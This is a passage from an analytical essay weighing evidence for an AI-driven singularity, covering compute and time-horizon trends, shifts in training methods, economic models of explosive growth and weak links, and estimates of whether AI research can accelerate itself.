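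A defender of Kurzweil could argue that calculations per second are the wrong thing to count. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured how much work the world's AI chips could do running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. That capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while raw 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold. Memory and the links between chips had also improved. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the same work, adds that moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 raised this capacity per chip eightfold, but that Epoch AI expects the next step to raise it only about 2.2-fold. When the researchers checked their measure against a real model, the GB300 reached about half of the calculated figure.

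The AI systems of 2026 run on computers that cost far more than $1,000. Their developers spent enough to get enormous amounts of computing power years before it would have become cheap on Kurzweil's curve.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was 39 minutes in December 2024.

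Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) then released estimates based on more tasks, which gave a doubling time of 89 days on data since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. The table shows how much these differences matter by extending each rate from o1 to a horizon of one working month, which takes about eight doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | One-month horizon reached |
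|---|---|---|
| 218 days | 3.2-fold | September 2029 |
| About four months | 8-fold | August 2027 |
| 89 days | 17-fold | November 2026 |

The last of these dates has just arrived, but METR's tests can't show whether a model has met it. In its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable because the test suite has too few tasks that the best models fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a range of 5 to 66 hours. Measured from o1, the low end of that range implies a doubling time of nearly five months, and the high end implies about two months.

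Errors in METR's time horizons affect forecasts less than errors in the horizons' growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that shift would move a forecast by about five months.

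A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed this easy stretch during 2023 and 2024, from GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes in 2023 to o1's of about forty. This probably makes a trend that starts in 2024 look too fast, but it can't explain the growth since o1.

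Performance on real work is lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours in the company's own research, well below what METR measured for the best models in February. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. He has a strong case about the current level of performance, but the growth rate is less clear, because a success rate that doubles in seven months is still rapid progress.

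The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release in November 2026, five points above the previous best and more than the trend predicted. The points work much like chess ratings, so we can't tell from a steady rise whether usefulness grows by constant amounts or by constant percentages.

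### What developers put in

These results depend on the number of chips, the quality of each chip, and the methods that turn computation into ability. A long trend in any output reflects the combined growth of all three.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold. Power use doubled each year. To reach fivefold growth in training compute, developers must also have trained for longer or used a larger share of their machines. Neither can continue for many years, because developers can't use more than all of a machine, and a model that takes much longer to train than the gap between models is out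 of date when it is finished.

The fivefold trend has had exceptions. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 (August 2025) than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet GPT-5 did better on most tests.

Epoch AI's sales data make it possible to separate higher spending from improvements in the chips. In constant dollars, buyers spent about $39 billion on the AI chips that Epoch covers in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025.

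| | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold |

Increased spending accounts for about two thirds of the two-year growth in computing power bought, measured on a logarithmic scale. If spending had stayed at its 2023 level, that computing power would have grown about 2.3-fold instead of almost 12-fold.

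Growth in computing power has already slowed. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold during 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for the next generation of chips.

Better methods are the hardest input to measure. Researchers usually measure them by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the computation needed for language models falls about threefold a year. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use time horizons to estimate a yearly saving of about 3.5-fold, but their 95% range runs from just under twofold to 37-fold.

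The price of a given benchmark result has fallen faster still, by five to ten times a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). Stewart (2026), in the October *Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's conclusion that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. These declines reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as better methods, so they overstate the gain from methods alone. Gundlach and colleagues also point out, however, that much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

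### A change of method in the middle of the trend

Until about 2024, developers improved language models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. They have since added two other uses of computing power:

- In reinforcement learning, the model tries to solve problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones.
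- In computation at the time of use, or inference, the model works through a problem at length before it answers.

In late 2026, OpenAI published a graph of its models' perplexity after pretraining. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pretraining has improved a great deal again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI accepts that it tested the models on a small sample of text.

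If the figures are roughly right, at least two resources produced the growth behind a smooth curve of AI ability from 2023 to 2026. Computing power for pretraining drove the early part, reinforcement learning and inference drove the middle, and all of them contribute now. This is the kind of replacement Kurzweil describes. But a growth rate measured across the whole period combines the effects of these resources, so a forecaster can't tell from the curve how long any of them will last.

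Developers could scale up reinforcement learning faster than their total budgets because they started with so little of it. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power for pretraining and 0.1 for reinforcement learning. Three tenfold increases in reinforcement learning raise the total from 100.1 to 101, then 110, then 200, so the developer gets a thousand times as much reinforcement learning for about twice the money. A fourth tenfold increase raises the total to 1,100, more than five times the previous total. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

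The new methods also improve a narrower range of tasks than pretraining does. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Time horizons are measured mostly on checkable software tasks, the kind that reinforcement learning improves most.

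METR has begun to correct for this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on some abilities was still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

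### Forecasts that start from the inputs

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare the two newer uses of computing power, reinforcement learning and inference. Multiplying the computing power for inference by 100 gave about the same gain as multiplying it for reinforcement learning by 10,000. He infers that further increases in reinforcement learning will soon be impractical, and that most later gains from this approach must come from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning has to be paid for every time someone uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training once. He expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

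His exchange rate between the two is uncertain. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Epoch AI objected that he had relied mainly on OpenAI's charts for o1, from which the company had removed the numbers on the horizontal axis. But the argument from the low base doesn't depend on the exact rate, because a budget that starts at a thousandth of the total can't keep growing faster than the total for long, however effective the spending is.

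Whitfill and colleagues make a more general forecast. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that efficiency improves through experiments, which also need computing power. For the second step they use Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, with experimental computing power in place of researchers. When computing power has grown steadily for some time, this gives

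growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power

Here a 1% increase in training compute raises the time horizon by γ percent, and a 1% increase in experimental compute raises efficiency by λ/β percent. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

The equation shows why it matters whether better methods depend on computing power. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45. At that value, fivefold yearly growth in training compute and threefold yearly growth in efficiency would double the horizon about every 7 months, as in METR's older data. If training compute then grew only twofold a year and efficiency kept its pace, the doubling time would lengthen to about 10 months. If efficiency growth slowed in proportion, the doubling time would be about 16 months.

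Under OpenAI's own spending projections, its computing power keeps growing at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. With these projections as input, the model's forecast for an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. The delay is seven years for an AI that succeeds 80% of the time, because more of the required improvement comes after the slowdown.

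The evidence for a constant γ comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not in method. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, with some levelling off at the top. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. The most important assumption is that experiments, not labour of any kind, limit the search for better methods. This assumption rules out the possibility that AI systems speed up that search by themselves.

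The model has also fit the data less well since its publication. Time horizons have grown faster than in 2019–2025, while the growth of new computing capacity has slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year. Worldwide capacity isn't the same as one company's research computing, but a fixed ratio between the growth rates of time horizons and computing looks doubtful. The most likely reason is the change in training method, since γ describes how well a particular method turns computation into ability.

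Other studies estimate the limits on each input directly. Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI judged in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. They expected electricity to be a tighter limit than the supply of chips or training data. Reaching that size would mean growth of a little over threefold a year from GPT-4's release, compared with the recent fivefold. Edelman and Ho, also of Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that growth will slow because larger data centres take longer to plan and build.

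### The trend so far

The record counts against all of these forecasts. AI progress has kept its pace or sped up throughout the change of method, and forecasters who expected the end of easy gains from pretraining to slow it in 2025 or 2026 were wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, based her forecast for 2026 on the long-run trend and then raised it a little, to a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) said that the forecast already seemed much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours.

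The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic opened its internal records. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

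Developers buy computing power for experiments as well as for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that increase reduces AI's share of the speed-up from METR's estimate of about 80% to less than half. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

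It is also unclear how much progress has accelerated. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's flat pretraining results for those years are consistent with slow growth, though they concern a different company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could show a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with the same rate before and after it, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

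A single jump and a lasting acceleration lead to very different forecasts. After a jump, growth continues at the old rate from a higher level, so a singularity by Kurzweil's definition comes a few months sooner. It would come much sooner only if doubling times kept shrinking, and two or three years of noisy data can't show that they will.

METR said in Infobae that it saw no sign of major obstacles to the trend in methods, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but that it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident. Another year of strong progress would not refute the forecasts based on inputs. Ord expects a slowdown from 2027, which can soon be tested, but OpenAI projects that computing power will keep growing at about its old rate until 2028, so the delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculate would mostly appear after that.

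## Whether AI can replace people as the growing resource

The old growth loop broke because richer parents had fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra people. But extra output can still buy machines, and if machines can do the work of researchers and everyone else, buying them has the same effect on growth as adding people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, describes a new loop in which more ideas raise output, more output funds more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. This is the strongest reply to the critics because one can agree with them that an old resource stopped growing and still argue that AI could replace it.

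Researchers who defend the reply mostly forecast explosive growth, which Davidson defines as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. Some of their equations go to infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the infinite-curve sense, but their forecasts are only of growth about ten times as fast as today's.

### A loop with machine workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by two Epoch AI researchers, express the loop in two equations. If machines can do all the work, output is

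Y = AK^β

where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, including the chips that run AI workers. A 1% rise in K raises output by β percent. People spend part of the output on more machines and part on research. Technology then follows the equation that Jones proposed for human researchers, with research spending, I, in place of their number:

dA/dt = δI^λ A^φ

If research spending grows steadily, technology grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast. So when output rises by 1%, and spending on machines and research rises with it, technology eventually improves by λ/(1 − φ) percent and K grows by 1%, which adds β percent to output. Growth accelerates if the two gains together exceed the 1% that paid for them:

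λ/(1 − φ) + β > 1

Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy put λ/(1 − φ) at about 0.32, so growth accelerates if β is above 0.68. When people do the work, K includes only ordinary equipment and buildings, and β is about a third, roughly capital's share of income. That is too low for growth to accelerate. If machines do all the work, β should be close to 1, because a second copy of every factory and its machine workers would produce as much as the first.

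Suppose output doubles, and spending on machines and research doubles with it. The research eventually improves technology enough to raise output by a factor of 1.25. If the workers are human, doubling the equipment raises output by another factor of 1.26, so output rises about 1.6-fold in total, less than the doubling that funded the spending. If the workers are machines, they double along with the equipment, and output rises 2.5-fold.

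The condition determines whether growth explodes but not how soon. With β and λ both at 1, an economy on the explosive path that was growing by 3% a year would take almost 140 years to reach infinite output. At 30% a year, it would take about 14. The timing therefore depends heavily on how quickly companies could add machine workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this with a simpler model in which technology doesn't improve at all. In the model, output grows by more than 30% a year if a machine worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people invest. They assume that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A computer that fast cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, so the economy would have to invest 20% of its output, an ordinary rate. But with Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations, the computer would have cost $150,000, and the economy would have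 had to invest all of its output. Both calculations assume that the software is as efficient as the brain.

### The odds and the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even. They report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The disagreement is larger than the difference between the two figures, because Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate also accounts for the chance that such AI never arrives.

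Davidson considers several objections: growth of 30% a year is far outside anything on record, no part of the economy shows signs of it, some tasks may be hard to automate, and research has diminishing returns. He finds some of these partly convincing but not decisive. He also cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the organisers showed the experts growth rates for the twentieth century only and did not mention advanced AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

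Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation particularly seriously among the nine objections they examine, though they think governments would have to coordinate worldwide and for a long time to prevent explosive growth. Other objections concern land and energy, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and customers who prefer human service. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits or scarce inputs rarely calculate how much growth those limits would still allow. This complaint seems fair, because if land and raw materials accounted for a tenth of output, β would fall to 0.9 and the sum would still be 1.22. Growth would keep accelerating unless they accounted for about a third of output.

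Davidson considers explosive growth a plausible departure from the steady trend, but he also considers stagnation highly plausible. Without advanced AI, a slower-growing population would supply fewer new researchers.

### What the old data still contribute

Davidson does base one argument on the old curve. He reasons that the loop between ideas and people made growth accelerate until about 1880, so by default we should expect a similar loop between ideas and machines to do the same. Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient figures weaken this argument, but they don't affect another of Davidson's arguments, which is based on growth models. Economists built many models to explain the steady growth of the past century, and most of these also predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. Erdil and Besiroglu say they find the basic picture persuasive even if their theory gets economic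 history wrong.

Defenders of this reply therefore use historical data mainly to measure parts of a mechanism, namely the return to research (0.32) and capital's share of income. The data also provide a rough test of the theory, which implies that growth should stop accelerating once population is no longer part of the feedback loop, as happened. But the 0.32 comes from human researchers working since the 1930s, so applying it to machine researchers in the 2040s is still an extrapolation.

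An error in that number matters less if β is 1, because any return to research above zero then satisfies the condition, and its size affects only the speed. Diminishing returns, which Thorstad emphasizes, therefore can't stop this loop by themselves, but work that machines can't do could.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2017, journal article 2021), Nordhaus looked for signs that information technology was already replacing other inputs. He used "singularity" to mean unbounded growth and, for practical purposes, dated it to the year growth passes 20%.

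His model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another as relative prices change. If it is above 1, producers spend a growing share of their money on information as information gets cheaper. The economy gradually turns into information that produces more information, and growth has no upper bound. If it is below 1, the share falls, and further improvements in computers eventually make almost no difference. In one simulation with constant labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth is modest for decades and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

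He tested for this with American data that end around 2014.

| Sign of a singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, possibly higher in recent years | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
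| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information's share of capital rising | Rising, though the share of computer equipment had recently fallen | Positive |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology, which would suggest that statistics miss some of its benefits | No broad increase | Negative |

The positive results suggest that a singularity is still distant. In the simulation, growth reaches 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If the trend since 2000 continues, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information's share of capital would take more than a century to get that high.

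Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products that were quickly getting cheaper. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, consumers shifted slightly away from such products, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1% a year. Even a shift towards them couldn't have produced unbounded growth, which in his model requires substitution in production.

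In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) put capital's share of income in American private business at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. If the share kept rising at that rate, about 0.4 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% around 2120. So the trend has not sped up since Nordhaus wrote, though his data and theirs cover slightly different parts of the economy.

I think these tests are good evidence that computers had not set off an economic explosion by 2014, but they provide little evidence about machines that could replace people altogether. Nordhaus recognizes the difference. Output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but has no limit when it needs none. An elasticity estimated while every aircraft still had a pilot can't show what happens when the last pilot is removed. His dates of 2100 and later are also extrapolations from the period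 before machines could replace people.

### Weak links

In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest form of automation. In their model, growth can explode if machines take over all the work of producing both goods and ideas. But if some essential tasks remain hard to improve, they can hold back growth, however good machines get at other tasks.

Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They assume that tasks complement one another, so that a large supply of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If machines could do tasks worth a share s of the economy in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

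(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and they estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for about a third.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
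| Remote work (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but a twentieth of the economy (95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would thus make Americans only 1 or 2% richer at the lower elasticities. In the last row, the same automation raises output either less than fourfold or 8,000-fold, depending on σ.

A limited gain can still cause explosive growth for a while. If machines took over 95% of the economy within ten years, output would grow by about 14% a year over that decade with σ at 0.3, and by 35% a year with σ at 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu present this as a separate argument for explosive growth, which holds even if growth later slows.

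Jones and Tonetti support their model with estimates of past automation. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in American business productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. But they asked ChatGPT when each task had been automated, a step they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people in business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

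They then simulate two futures. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The second simulation starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

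The slow simulation is less reassuring than it looks. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of all the feedback in a number Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one, so a small error in the inputs could move the slow one past the threshold. Below the threshold, growth eventually settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1% a year, as they assume, the economy would eventually grow by 19% a year. With population growth of 0.3% it would be 5.7%, and with a constant population growth would fade to zero. In the slow simulation, then, machines make each additional person far more valuable, but long-run growth still depends on adding people.

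In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor objects that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. He or she expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and contrasts this with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario (closer to 10% in the March version of their paper). Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that weak links are the main reason economists and AI optimists expect such different futures.

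Much of this disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. If it can do every task at least as cheaply as a person, no weak links remain and σ hardly matters, but if it can do only 95% of them, σ matters enormously. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects people to keep choosing which problems computers should work on, and argues that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Past automation can show how much the remaining human tasks have held back growth, but not whether people will still be needed for any tasks.

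### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI research is a small part of the economy, so machines could take it over long before they take over everything else. This brings in the self-improvement sense of "singularity". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

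- the return to research, meaning how much more efficient AI methods become for each 1% of extra research effort;
- the extra research effort that comes from an AI model one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of index points gained when methods become more efficient by a factor of e (about 2.7).

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of methods have both been roughly tripling each year. They put the last quantity at about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, a one-point improvement in the models must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

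They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound increase of about 9% per point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

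Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger. Their margin is thin enough that another estimate they cite would reverse the result. If methods become ten times more efficient each year, not three, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9% estimate of the actual figure. That 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8, each of those was worth about 17% or more, above even the original threshold.

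Cunningham and colleagues, however, think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of between 1.4-fold and twofold, which works out at 2 to 4% a point and meets neither threshold. People are also only one input to research, so doubling each engineer's output less than doubles total research effort.

### What the companies report

Nearly all the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from companies that sell AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings. Cunningham and colleagues list other figures reported by AI companies. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says its Mythos Preview model made better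 research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

All these numbers are rising, but none measures how much faster research is going. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and a 100-fold rise in a share may start from almost nothing. If the 26% refers to researchers' time, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before even if Claude did its share instantly.

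METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before is better evidence, because it measures progress rather than effort. The work Claude leads can't explain the whole speedup. Either Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, or something else contributed, such as the extra computing power for experiments that Tadepalli points to. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could help settle the question by publishing what they spend on people, experiments and AI labour. They could also run randomized trials to measure what a better model adds.

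### Scarce computing power

Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop. AI research involves testing ideas, and most tests require training a model. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a company had a million AI researchers and the same number of chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments. But better researchers might choose better experiments, or learn more from small ones.

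To measure how well researchers can replace experiments, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies responded when the relative price of the two changed. Their results were inconclusive, so both sides still rely largely on judgement.

Training can also be a bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues found that improved methods bring larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which ability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing power for training. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing without more computing power.

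A company whose models improve can earn more and buy more chips, so computing power is also part of a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their 15% threshold because they expect it to work more slowly. New chips need factories and power stations, and in the first three months of 2026 local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

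The loop may also speed up only some kinds of progress. If AI systems improve mainly at tasks whose answers a program can check, they could make AI research much faster while contributing little to the rest of the economy. Naam's contrast between tidy benchmarks and real work applies here too. This acceleration would be a singularity in the self-improvement sense, at least for a while, without the explosive growth that Davidson discusses.

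Cunningham and Whitfill, another of the paper's authors, wrote in an informal note for METR that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. I think they are right, but the same lack of evidence makes it hard to be confident that an acceleration is coming.

Even a lasting acceleration need not reach infinity. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a singularity requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each model designs the next and every generation takes six months to build, there are only twenty generations in ten years. Even if each generation improved on the last by a larger factor than the one before, making growth faster than exponential, ability would still be finite at the end of the ten years. For a singularity, the time per generation,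 including training and testing, would have to fall from six months to weeks, then hours, then seconds.
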